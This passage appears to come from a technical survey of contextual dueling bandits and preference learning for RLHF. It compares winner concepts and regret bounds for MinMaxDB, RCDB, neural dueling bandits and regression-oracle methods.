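Dudík and colleagues introduced this solution, the von Neumann winner, for dueling bandits and proved that it always exists. It is a randomized strategy that never loses on average in a game where two players each pick an arm and the first player receives $P(a,b)$ from the second. The game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that such a strategy exists. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adopts a version that penalizes moving away from a reference model.

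If a latent reward exists, the arm with the highest reward is the Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winner. Otherwise these can be different arms. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A is then the Condorcet winner, and therefore the von Neumann winner, but B is the Borda winner, with a score of 0.74 to A's 0.51. Akash and colleagues argue that the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better in such cases.

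Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of an arm can change the Borda winner. If we add three copies of C to the original example, B's score rises to 0.52 and A's falls to 0.48, so B goes from the lowest score to the highest. This could matter for a chatbot that samples several nearly identical answers. The von Neumann winner changes only in that C's 60% is divided among C and its copies. Oddly, though, it shows C most of the time, even though four of the ten users like C least and only two like A least.

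### Competing with a set of policies

To include contexts, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy $\pi$ in some set $\Pi$ as an arm in a larger game. Their measure, policy regret, compares the learner with the single policy that would have done best against the arms it offered:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac12\sum_{t=1}^T\big[P_t(\pi(c_t),a_t)+P_t(\pi(c_t),b_t)\big].$$

In the example, a learner that always offers A has a regret of 0.2 per round, because C beats A 60% of the time. If the learner instead draws both arms from the von Neumann winner, no fixed policy has an advantage over it on average.

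Their method with the lowest regret runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. One copy picks $a_t$ and the other picks $b_t$, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Each copy earns nearly as much as the best fixed policy would have earned in its place, with a shortfall $S$ of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$. Hence, for every policy,

$$\sum_tP_t(\pi(c_t),b_t)\le\sum_tP_t(a_t,b_t)+S,\qquad \sum_tP_t(\pi(c_t),a_t)\le\sum_tP_t(b_t,a_t)+S .$$

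The two copies' gains sum to zero, so adding the two inequalities cancels the sums on the right and bounds the policy regret by $S$. This argument requires neither a latent reward nor realizability, and it still holds if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences.

If a policy has 1,000 yes-or-no settings, there are $2^{1000}$ policies. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 693, so the regret bound remains useful, but no computer could store a weight for every policy.

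Dudík and colleagues therefore offer two other algorithms, which use an ordinary classification program to search the policies. In both, the learner shows random pairs for $m$ rounds and uses the results to estimate how often each policy would beat each of the others. It then computes an approximate von Neumann winner and follows it from then on. Exploration adds at most about $m$ to the regret, and estimation errors add about $KT\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/m}$. The best choice of $m$ gives regret of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\log|\Pi|)^{1/3}$.

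Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Even these algorithms are tractable mainly in theory, because with five arms, a million policies and a million rounds, their formulas give about eight billion calls to the classification program, ignoring constants. The paper left open whether any algorithm could combine $\sqrt T$ regret with efficient computation.

### MinMaxDB and best-response regret

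Saha and Krishnamurthy found such an algorithm under the assumption of realizability. They also made the benchmark stricter. Let $f(c)[a,b]$ be the expected value of $P(a,b)$ in context $c$. The best-response regret of a round is

$$\max_a\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[f(c_t)[a,a_t]+f(c_t)[a,b_t]\big],$$

where the expectation is over the learner's random choice of pair. One can think of an opponent who knows the true preferences and the probabilities with which the learner picks its arms, and who can choose a different reply in every round. Policy regret can exceed the total by at most order $\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|}$, so a bound on best-response regret covers both.

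The opponent must not see which pair the learner draws. In the example, the safest pair is A with C, and C still has an average advantage of 0.1 over that pair. An opponent who saw the pair could therefore force a regret of at least 0.1 in every round. If the opponent sees only the probabilities, a learner that draws both arms from the von Neumann winner has zero regret.

Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, uses a regression routine that predicts each outcome from earlier ones. $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ is an upper limit on how much the routine's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class. In each round, MinMaxDB takes three steps:

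1. The routine predicts the outcome $\hat Y[a,b]$ for every pair of arms in the current context.
2. The learner finds probabilities $p$ for the $K$ arms such that every arm $i$ satisfies
$$\sum_b\hat Y[i,b]\,p[b]+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p[i]}\le\frac{5K}{\gamma},$$
where $\gamma$ controls how much the learner explores.
3. It draws both arms independently from $p$, and the routine learns from the result.

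The sum in the second step is arm $i$'s predicted advantage over the learner's mix. If $p[i]$ is small, the other term is large, so the learner can give an arm a small probability only if it predicts that the arm will clearly lose. Since $p[i]$ is always at least $2/(5K+\gamma)$, the learner never stops offering any arm.

The minimax theorem also implies that such probabilities exist. A learner that knew the opponent's mix in advance could copy it. The predicted advantage would then be zero, and the average of $1/p[i]$ under the opponent's mix would be at most $K$. By the theorem, the learner can do as well without this knowledge.

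The regret bound follows in a few lines. Let $e[i,b]$ be the error of the prediction $\hat Y[i,b]$. Arm $i$'s true advantage over the mix is its predicted advantage plus the average error $\sum_bp[b]\,e[i,b]$. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

$$\sum_bp[b]\,e[i,b]\le\frac{1}{\gamma\,p[i]}+\frac\gamma4\sum_bp[i]\,p[b]\,e[i,b]^2 .$$

The condition on $p$ covers the term with $1/p[i]$. The last sum is at most the expected squared error on the pair that the learner draws. The regret of a round is therefore at most $5K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times that squared error. Under realizability, the squared errors add up to at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives

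$$\text{best-response regret}\le\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)} .$$

For a finite class of functions, $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ is of order the logarithm of the number of functions. If preferences are linear in $d$ features of each pair, a suitable routine achieves about $d\log(T/d)$. With 10 features and 5 arms, MinMaxDB's bound is then 0.42 per round after 10,000 comparisons and 0.05 after a million, on a scale where 1 means the opponent always wins. Online gradient descent needs less computation, but its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, which raises MinMaxDB's bound to order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$.

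MinMaxDB needs no latent reward, but it assumes realizability and a preference function that stays the same over time. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that the proof can be extended to slow drift. The number of arms appears in the bound because the learner must keep trying each one, so the guarantee suits a system that chooses among five candidate answers better than one that can write any answer. For linear preferences, Saha and Krishnamurthy describe an optimistic alternative, taken from research on multi-player games, whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ regardless of the number of arms.

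The curvature constant $\kappa$ is absent from this bound largely because the bound measures regret in win probabilities, not in latent reward.

### Why Borda regret grows faster

A learner can also aim for the Borda winner. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) defines regret as the sum of the two offered arms' shortfalls in Borda score. The set of arms is fixed, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is a known link function of $\theta^\top\phi_{ij}$, where $\phi_{ij}$ is a feature vector for the pair. The model allows cycles of preference because $\phi_{ij}$ need not be the difference between the two arms' features.

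Finding the Borda winner is easy if regret includes only one arm's shortfall in each duel. The learner can use any ordinary bandit algorithm to choose a candidate and duel it against a random opponent, since the candidate's chance of winning equals its Borda score. But the random opponents are often poor arms, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ if their shortfalls are included too.

Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret of this kind is unavoidable. In their hard problem, half the arms are good and half are bad. Any two good arms tie, so duels between them don't reveal which is best. The good arms differ only in how often they beat the bad ones, for example 76% of the time instead of 74%. This couldn't happen if a latent reward explained the choices, because two arms that tie would have equal rewards and beat every other arm equally often.

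A rough calculation gives the $T^{2/3}$ rate. If the best arm's Borda score is $\Delta$ higher than the next best, identifying it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ duels with bad arms, each of which adds constant regret. A learner that skips these duels loses about $\Delta$ per round, or $\Delta T$ in total. Regret is therefore at least about $\min(1/\Delta^2, \Delta T)$. The two terms are equal at $\Delta=T^{-1/3}$, where both are $T^{2/3}$.

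With $d$ features, each of the $d$ unknown weights can be positive or negative, and getting the signs wrong loses about $d\Delta$ per round. Balancing $1/\Delta^2$ against $d\Delta T$ gives $(dT)^{2/3}$, the order of the lower bound that Wu and colleagues prove. In an ordinary linear bandit, the learner loses less while exploring once it has discarded the worst arms, but here it needs those arms in order to learn.

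A simple explore-then-commit algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms and the curvature constant. It uses $N$ labels on pairs chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty, as in the experimental design of Scheid and colleagues, then estimates all the Borda scores and duels the apparent winner against itself for the remaining rounds. The estimates are off by about $d/\sqrt N$. Exploration adds about $N$ to the regret and the remaining rounds add about $dT/\sqrt N$, so setting $N=(dT)^{2/3}$ balances the two. For a small number of arms, Wu and colleagues improve the bound to order $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They also give an algorithm that achieves this rate when an adversary changes the weights in every round.

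With 10 features, and ignoring constants, reducing the regret per round to 0.01 would take 100 million comparisons at the rate $(dT)^{2/3}$, compared with a million at $d\sqrt T$. The slower rate is a worst case. If a latent reward exists, regret can again grow at the $\sqrt T$ rate. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so a difference in Borda score is at most a quarter of the difference in reward, and any algorithm with low regret in latent reward also has low Borda regret.

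The rate is also lower if the gaps between arms stay fixed as $T$ grows. For a finite set of arms without contexts, Akash and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than $\log^2T$. The gaps appear only in a $\log T$ term, which is divided by their squares, whereas regret against a Condorcet winner involves the gaps themselves. The difference arises because each exploratory duel to find the Borda winner can have constant regret, however close the leading arms are.

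### False labels

Some labels can also be false even when the reward model is right. In their 2024 paper on adversarial feedback, Di and colleagues again assume linear latent rewards, but they let an adversary flip up to $C$ labels after seeing each chosen pair and the person's true answer. The adversary could represent an organized group of raters who want a chatbot to promote a product.

Flipped labels can badly distort the ordinary estimate. In the linear proof, the error in the weights depended on the accumulated noise, and each label's effect was proportional to its comparison's uncertainty $w_s$. This uncertainty can be as large as 1, so $C$ flipped labels can add about $C$ to the confidence ellipsoid's radius $\beta$, which is normally of order $\sqrt d$. The regret bound then gains a term of order $C\sqrt{dT}$. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, 100 flipped labels would add about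 32,000 to the bound, more than the largest possible regret if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Di and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB), gives less weight to labels from uncertain comparisons. The weight of the label from round $s$ is

$$\nu_s=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{w_s}\Big\},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sqrt d}{C},$$

leaving out $\kappa$. With 10 features and 100 flipped labels, $\alpha$ is about 0.03, and a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.3 gets a weight of about 0.1. No single label can now shift the estimate by more than about $\alpha$, so all the flipped labels together add at most $\alpha C=\sqrt d$ to the radius, which therefore stays at its usual order.

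The disadvantage is that the learner also gains less from honest labels about unfamiliar comparisons. The elliptical potential lemma shows how much less. A round with a reduced weight adds $\nu_sw_s^2=\alpha w_s$ to the sum that the lemma limits to order $d$, up to logarithms. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most about $d/\alpha=\sqrt d\,C$. Multiplying by the radius gives a regret of order $dC$, and the remaining rounds contribute $d\sqrt T$ as before. The total is of order

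$$d\sqrt T+dC .$$

In the numerical example, both terms are 1,000. Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. Their sharper bound for the logistic function, described earlier, still has $\kappa$ in the term with $C$, because the adversary can flip the labels of nearly certain duels.

If the adversary flips a fixed share of the labels, $C$ is proportional to $T$, so the bound grows linearly too. With 10 features and 1% of labels flipped, $dC$ is $0.1T$, so the bound never falls below 0.1 per round. The lower bound means no algorithm can avoid linear regret in the worst case. Suppose one of two arms has a reward 0.2 higher and wins 55% of duels. By flipping 5% of the labels, the adversary can make each arm appear to win half the duels, so the learner can't tell which arm is better, however long it runs.

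Careless mistakes are much less harmful than errors that depend on what people are comparing, which lead to linear regret. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the pair, the win probability becomes $0.1+0.8\,\sigma(z)$. This is a flatter link function, so a learner that knows the error rate still has regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a larger constant.

RCDB requires $C$, the number of flipped labels, or an upper limit on it. The regret guarantee fails if the true number exceeds the limit. Setting the limit to $\sqrt T$ doesn't change the order of the regret bound, but it allows only 100 flipped labels in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million, so the tolerated share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Di and colleagues cite a proof for ordinary linear bandits that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on uncorrupted data can't guarantee sublinear regret once corruption reaches order $\sqrt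 T$.

### A wrong function class

A learner can also fail because its function class doesn't contain the true function, which is called misspecification. Cyclic preferences cause this when the learner assumes a latent reward. Suppose it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the choices of the ten users, with every pair equally common. The estimated rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but A loses to C 60% of the time. A learner that offered only A because of this fit would have a best-response regret of 0.2 in every round.

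More data with the same mix of pairs would not correct the error. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks arms by their Borda scores, but if nearly all the duels were between A and C, it would rank C above A. The fit of a misspecified reward model therefore depends on which pairs people compared, whereas a correct model would in the long run give the same answer for any sufficiently varied set of pairs.

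If the misfit is small, the usual result is an extra regret term proportional to $\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the best function in the class. MinMaxDB's proof shows where such a term comes from. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that the proof uses realizability only to limit the total squared error of the predictions. They don't work out the case of a misfit, but an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in every round adds at most $\varepsilon^2T$ to that total in expectation. If the learner knows $\varepsilon$ and adjusts $\gamma$, the bound becomes

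$$\sqrt{5KT\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+\varepsilon^2T\big)}\le\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}+\varepsilon\sqrt{5K}\,T .$$

For five arms, the last term is $5\varepsilon T$. An error of one percentage point in the win probabilities is 0.02 on the scale of $P$, so the bound allows a regret of 0.1 per round, however large $T$ is.

In linear contextual bandits with directly observed rewards, a misfit of $\varepsilon$ can force regret of more than $\varepsilon$ per round in the worst case. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$. With 100 features, a misfit of 0.01 can lead to regret of about 0.1 per round. Saha's reduction from linear bandits to duels doesn't seem to require exactly linear rewards, so if the lower bound holds for linear bandits with Gumbel noise, a similar one should hold for duels. The regret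 of the algorithms in the 2021 paper depends on the misfit over the contexts that actually occur, which can be much smaller than the largest misfit, and the algorithms don't need to know it in advance.

Some misfits do little harm, because a learner only has to identify the best arm and can be wrong about how bad the others are. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies errors that are at most a fraction $\rho$ of each arm's shortfall from the best arm, so the model is exact for the best arm. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes a result of this kind in which a standard optimistic algorithm keeps its $\sqrt T$ regret if $\rho$ is of order $1/(d\sqrt{\log T})$. For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3% of the shortfall, ignoring constants. It also constructs problems with sublinear regret in which the misfit is larger than the gaps between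 arms. These results, too, concern direct rewards.

According to Saha and Krishnamurthy, sublinear best-response regret is impossible without a limit on the misfit. Sublinear policy regret is still achievable because its benchmark includes only the policies available to the learner, but the $\sqrt T$ algorithm of Dudík and colleagues must track all of them. In ordinary contextual bandits, efficient algorithms avoid this by estimating every policy's regret to within about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that this technique fails for duels.

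Their counterexample has three arms. Arm $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, while $b$ beats $c$ by a tiny margin. The regret of $c$ equals this margin, and only duels between $b$ and $c$ can measure it. Each such duel has a regret of one half, because $a$ always beats $b$. Measuring the margin to within about $1/\sqrt T$ takes on the order of $T$ duels, so the total regret is linear in $T$.

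A learner can do well without this measurement by offering $a$ in every round. The proof therefore rules out a technique but doesn't show that efficient algorithms are impossible. Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ policy regret without realizability.

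## Proofs for general function classes and neural networks

A larger class of reward functions is more likely to contain the true one, and neural networks are the obvious choice for such a class. Some proofs analyze the network itself, but only when it is so wide that it behaves like a linear model. Others assume that the learner has a training routine with low prediction error, but don't specify how to build one.

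### The neural dueling bandit

Verma and colleagues replace the linear reward with a fully connected network $h(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the feature vector of an arm in its context. The network has $L$ layers, with $m$ units in each hidden layer, and each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Its weights $\theta$ start at random values $\theta_0$ that make every output zero. The learner trains the network by minimizing

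$$\mathcal L_t(\theta)=-\frac1m\sum_{s<t}\Big[y_s\log\sigma(\Delta_s)+(1-y_s)\log\sigma(-\Delta_s)\Big]+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the predicted reward gap between the two arms offered in round $s$. The loss has the same form as for linear rewards, except that the penalty is on moving away from $\theta_0$.

As in the linear proof, the learner chooses a greedy arm and an optimistic arm to compare with it, but it must measure uncertainty differently because the network has no fixed features in which the reward is linear. Verma and colleagues use the gradient $g(x)$ of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialization, which has one entry per weight. If two arms have similar gradients, training on one also changes the prediction for the other. They compute the uncertainty of a comparison with the linear formula, using $g(x)/\sqrt m$ in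 place of the features.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, average regret satisfies

$$R_T\le\tfrac32\Big(\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d+2\log\tfrac1\delta}+B\sqrt{\kappa\lambda}+1\Big)\sqrt{2c_0\tilde d\,T}+1 .$$

Here $c_0$ bounds the squared distance between two arms' scaled gradients, and $B$ is a norm constant that measures how hard the true rewards are for the network to represent. If $\kappa$ and $B$ are fixed, regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$. The Thompson sampling version has the same rate.

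The effective dimension $\tilde d$ takes the place of the number of features. Let $H'$ be the sum of $zz^\top/m$ over all pairs of available arms in all rounds, where $z$ is the difference between the two gradients. Then

$$\tilde d=\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{H'}{\kappa\lambda}\Big),$$

so each eigenvalue $e$ of $H'/(\kappa\lambda)$ adds $\log(1+e)$. Twenty directions with an eigenvalue of 150 give an effective dimension of about 100. Another 40,000 directions with an eigenvalue of only 0.01 would add about 400, so many weak directions can matter more than a few strong ones.

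Verma and colleagues expect $\tilde d$ to be larger than in ordinary neural bandits, because $H'$ includes every pair of arms and not just every arm. But within a round,

$$\sum_{i<j}(g_i-g_j)(g_i-g_j)^\top\preceq K\sum_i g_ig_i^\top,$$

so after division by $\kappa$ the matrix is at most $K/\kappa$ times the ordinary one. With five arms and $\kappa=9.5$, the effective dimension is no larger than usual, up to a logarithmic factor. The additional regret then comes from the factor $\kappa$ in front.

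The bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 1.1 million comparisons if we set $\tilde d=100$, $\kappa=9.5$, $c_0=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ and leave out the $B$ term.

### Why a very wide network is almost linear

In a network where each of $m$ hidden units contributes $1/\sqrt m$ times the product of one incoming and one outgoing weight, changing every weight by about $1/\sqrt m$ is enough to change the output by 1. The terms linear in these changes add up to about 1, while the products of two changes add up to at most about $1/\sqrt m$. With a million units, the output is therefore linear in the weight changes to within about 0.1%. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, after the matrix $H$ of inner products between the arms' gradients.

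Verma and colleagues' proof has three steps. It first shows that if the network is wide enough, some weights $\theta^*$ close to $\theta_0$ satisfy

$$r(x)=g(x)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0)$$

for all $TK$ feature vectors in the run. The true rewards are then exactly linear in the gradients, whatever the reward function is. If $\mathbf r$ is the vector of these rewards, $B$ must be at least $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf r^\top H^{-1}\mathbf r}$. A complicated reward function is therefore allowed, but it makes $B$ large.

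Next, the proof shows that training hardly moves the weights. At $\theta_0$, the network predicts a gap of zero for every pair, so each label costs $\log2$ and the total loss is below $t/m$. Training doesn't increase the loss, so the penalty is also below $t/m$ and

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{2t}{\lambda m}} .$$

Finally, for such small movements, the network's output differs from its linear approximation by at most $\epsilon$, which shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$. The linear proof then applies, with an extra regret of $3\epsilon$ per round.

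### The required width

These errors add up to $3\epsilon T$, so the proof needs $\epsilon$ to be of order $1/T$. The appendix gives four conditions on the width, for some constant $C$:

$$\begin{aligned}
m&\ge C\,T^4K^4L^6\log(T^2K^2L/\delta)/\lambda_0^4,\\
m/(\log m)^3&\ge C\,\kappa^3T^8L^{21}\lambda^{-5},\\
m/(\log m)^3&\ge C\,\kappa^3T^{14}L^{21}\lambda^{-11}\ell^6,\\
m/(\log m)^3&\ge C\,T^{14}L^{18}\lambda^{-8}.
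\end{aligned}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, and $\ell$ is the steepest slope of the link function, which is 1/4 for the logistic function. The width must therefore grow at least like $T^{14}$. Ignoring constants, 100 comparisons require $10^{28}$ units per layer, and a million comparisons, roughly the number at which the bound became informative in the example above, require $10^{84}$. The developer also has to fix the number of comparisons in advance, because doubling it multiplies the required width by 16,384.

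The exponent 14 seems to come partly from an algebra error. The weights move by an amount of order $\sqrt t$, and the linearization error scales as the 4/3 power of that amount. That gives $t^{2/3}$, but the paper has $t^{4/3}$. With $t^{2/3}$, the same steps require a width of order $T^{10}$, which is still far beyond any real network.

### How the bound can become linear

The proof also requires $\tilde d$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Verma and colleagues compare this to the eigenvalue condition of Bengs and colleagues, but their condition is easier to satisfy than the comparison suggests. Because $\tilde d$ depends on all the available arms, a learner can settle on the best arm without violating it. However, the growth condition conflicts with the proof's assumption that $\lambda_0$ is positive.

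Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, found this conflict in the bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, the algorithms for ordinary bandits that Verma and colleagues adapted. If every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least $\lambda_0$, every direction adds to the effective dimension, and there are as many directions as feature vectors. The same calculation for duels gives

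$$\tilde d\ge T(K-1)\log\!\Big(1+\frac{K\lambda_0}{\kappa\lambda}\Big).$$

With 10,000 rounds, five arms and $\lambda_0/(\kappa\lambda)=0.01$, the effective dimension is at least 1,950, but it should be well below $\sqrt T=100$. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, the regret bound grows like $T^{3/2}$, which is worse than linear.

In practice $\lambda_0$ would probably shrink as more vectors crowd into the same feature space and some become nearly identical. The effective dimension can then stay small, but $\mathbf r^\top H^{-1}\mathbf r$ divides by the eigenvalues, so directions with small eigenvalues can make $B$ large. Deb and colleagues prove that if the reward vector has a component of constant size along every eigenvector, the bound is at least of order $T$ regardless of the eigenvalues. Their example, a vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, can't exist in more than two dimensions,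 but the argument needs only components of constant size. Increasing the penalty $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it lowers $\tilde d$ but multiplies the $B$ term by $\sqrt\lambda$.

These results concern the bounds rather than the algorithms' actual regret. The bound can still be sublinear if the reward depends mostly on the strong directions, that is, if it is simple in terms of the features of a randomly initialized network. This condition might hold for a reward that varies smoothly with an answer's length but fail for one that changes when a single digit in the answer is wrong.

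### How a pretrained reward model differs

A reward model used in RLHF doesn't fit these assumptions. Its size doesn't grow with the number of labels. It starts from a pretrained language model, whereas the theorem assumes random weights and an initial output of zero. Fine-tuning can change its hidden features, for example by making the model more sensitive to factual errors, but features hardly change in the wide-network regime. Developers stop after a limited number of stochastic gradient steps, while the proof requires weights at which the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. Verma and colleagues' own experiments also depart from the assumptions, since they use a width of 50 and recompute the gradients at the current weights.

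A developer could instead use the gradients at the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning moved the weights only a little, the model might still be nearly linear in these gradients, and they would probably give a smaller effective dimension than gradients at random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its proof uses properties of random weights.

### Using only the last layer

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* describes NVLDB, an algorithm that trains the whole network but computes uncertainty from only the $d$ outputs of the last hidden layer, treating them as fixed features. It only inverts a $d\times d$ matrix, and the paper reports a speedup of about 28 times over using the full gradient. The speedup would be much larger for a reward model with billions of weights and a few thousand features in its last layer.

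If $v_t$ is the variance of the label in round $t$, the regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{dT}+d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_tv_t}+\frac{d^3\,T}{m^{1/6}}E^{4/3},$$

where $E$ measures the distance between the true rewards and the network's predictions, weighted by $H^{-1}$. The last term is there because the hidden layers keep changing, so old labels relate to features that no longer exist. It stops growing with $T$ if the width is of order $T^6$ and $E$ stays bounded. For 100 comparisons, that is a trillion units per layer.

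The reduction from $T^{14}$ to $T^6$ comes mainly from a better bound on the last layer's weights. The maximum likelihood estimate of these weights has no explicit formula, so the proof first shows that their norm is at most of order $\sqrt t$. It then uses this rough bound and the width to show that the norm stays below a constant.

For a network of fixed width, the last term is linear in $T$. With $d=5$ and $m=100$, the values in the paper's main experiments, it is about 58 per round if $E=1$, but regret can't exceed 2 per round for rewards between −1 and 1. Reducing the term to 2 per round would take a width of about 60 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the sublinear regret that the paper reports in these experiments.

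The variance term can be at most 35% below its worst-case value, because the variance of a Bradley–Terry label is always between 0.105 and 0.25 when rewards are between −1 and 1. The learner also divides each label's weight by the label's estimated variance, which is the right approach if every label measures the reward gap directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, labels with low variance carry the least information about the gap, so the sharper linear proofs do the opposite and give these labels less weight.

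### A single unit can have a huge eluder dimension

Algorithms for general reward classes, such as GINOP and SI-CDB, don't require a wide network, but their bounds depend on the class's eluder dimension. This can be enormous even for one ReLU unit. Take unit vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with angles of at least 60 degrees between them, and let

$$f_i(x)=\max\{0,\;2x_i^\top x-1\}.$$

The function $f_i$ equals 1 at $x_i$ and 0 at all the other vectors, so it agrees with the zero function on every earlier point but differs from it by 1 at $x_i$. Each point is therefore independent of the points before it, and the eluder dimension at any scale below 1 is at least $N$.

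In 24 dimensions, there are 196,560 such vectors, although the unit has only 25 parameters. In 100 dimensions, there are more than three million.

The difficulty lies in the learning problem itself, not just in the definition. If the arms are these 196,560 vectors and the true reward is one of the functions $f_i$, all arms but one have zero reward. A duel between two zero-reward arms is a coin flip that reveals nothing about which arm is the good one. Even without repeating an arm, the learner would need about 49,000 duels on average before the good arm appeared. Real reward functions are presumably less erratic, so a useful bound would have to assume some regularity that the network architecture alone doesn't guarantee.

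### Assuming a good regression routine

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, does not require an analysis of the network. Like MinMaxDB, it uses an online regression routine, whose total loss must exceed that of the best function in the class by at most $\Upsilon$, for any sequence of contexts. The class must contain the true preference function, and none of its functions may produce cyclic preferences.

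In each round, the learner considers all functions whose predictions on past labeled pairs are close to those of the routine. It lists the arms that are best under at least one of these functions. If the list contains only one arm, the learner offers it twice and doesn't request a label. Otherwise, it draws a pair from the list and requests a label. It draws pairs uniformly at first, and switches to MinMaxDB's rule once its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches order $\sqrt{KT/\Upsilon}$.

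Let $\dim$ be the eluder dimension at scale $\Delta$, the smallest gap between the best and second-best arm in any context. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{regret}\le\min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\Upsilon},\ \frac{K^2\Upsilon^2\dim}{\Delta}\Big\},\qquad
\text{labels}\le\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{K^3\Upsilon^3\dim^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

where regret is the sum of both arms' shortfalls. For five arms, $\Upsilon=\dim=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the second expression for labels is 1.25 billion. Until then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner saves a single label. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound is only of order $K/\Delta^2$, which is 500 here, so their bound has the right dependence on $\Delta$ but could be much too high in the other quantities.

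A second theorem does not require a minimum gap. Its bound on the number of labels includes the term $T_\epsilon^2\Upsilon/K$, where $T_\epsilon$ is the number of rounds in which the two best arms differ by at most $\epsilon$. If 1% of prompts have two nearly equal best answers, this term is $0.0002T^2$ in the example, which exceeds $T$ once $T$ is above 5,000.

The regret bound $\sqrt{KT\Upsilon}$ doesn't contain the eluder dimension, so it also applies to neural networks if $\Upsilon$ is small. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ functions, so $\Upsilon$ can be on the order of the natural logarithm of that number, about 78 billion. With five arms, the bound then becomes informative after nearly 100 billion comparisons. The routine that achieves this value of $\Upsilon$ must also track every function in the class, and *Contextual Bandits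 with Smooth Regret* (2022) rules out such enumeration as computationally infeasible for large classes.

Deb and colleagues propose a practical routine, gradient descent on a very wide network with slightly perturbed outputs. They claim that its total squared error exceeds that of the best network in hindsight by only order $\log T$, which would make regret in ordinary bandits of order $\sqrt{KT}$, whatever the effective dimension. But the claim can't hold for noisy labels. If each label is a fair coin flip, any prediction made in advance has an expected squared error of at least 1/4, so the expected total is at least $T/4$. The proof assumes that the network can fit all $T$ labels perfectly in hindsight, so the difference grows linearly in $T$. A corrected version would have to limit how complicated the true rewards are, as $\tilde d$ and $B$ do in the wide-network proof.

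### Training on batches

Developers normally train reward models on batches of labels, not one label at a time. An offline regression oracle formalizes this. It takes independent examples from one distribution and returns a function with small expected error on new examples from that distribution. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) introduced a general form of this assumption for ordinary contextual bandits to turn supervised learning guarantees into regret bounds.

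A bandit learner complicates this because the arms it offers, and therefore the distribution of its data, change as it learns. The usual remedy is to keep the selection rule fixed for a block of rounds, retrain at the end and make the next block twice as long. A million rounds then require about 20 training runs. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, obtain near-optimal regret for large sets of arms with order $\log T$ training runs, or $\log\log T$ if $T$ is known. Deb and colleagues point out that the earlier method of this kind, unlike online routines, needs contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

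Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, present an algorithm for duels over continuous sets of arms, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The algorithm assumes no latent reward and solves a regularized version of the game between the learner and an opponent who picks the best reply. In their conference slides, they describe the results as applying to special classes.

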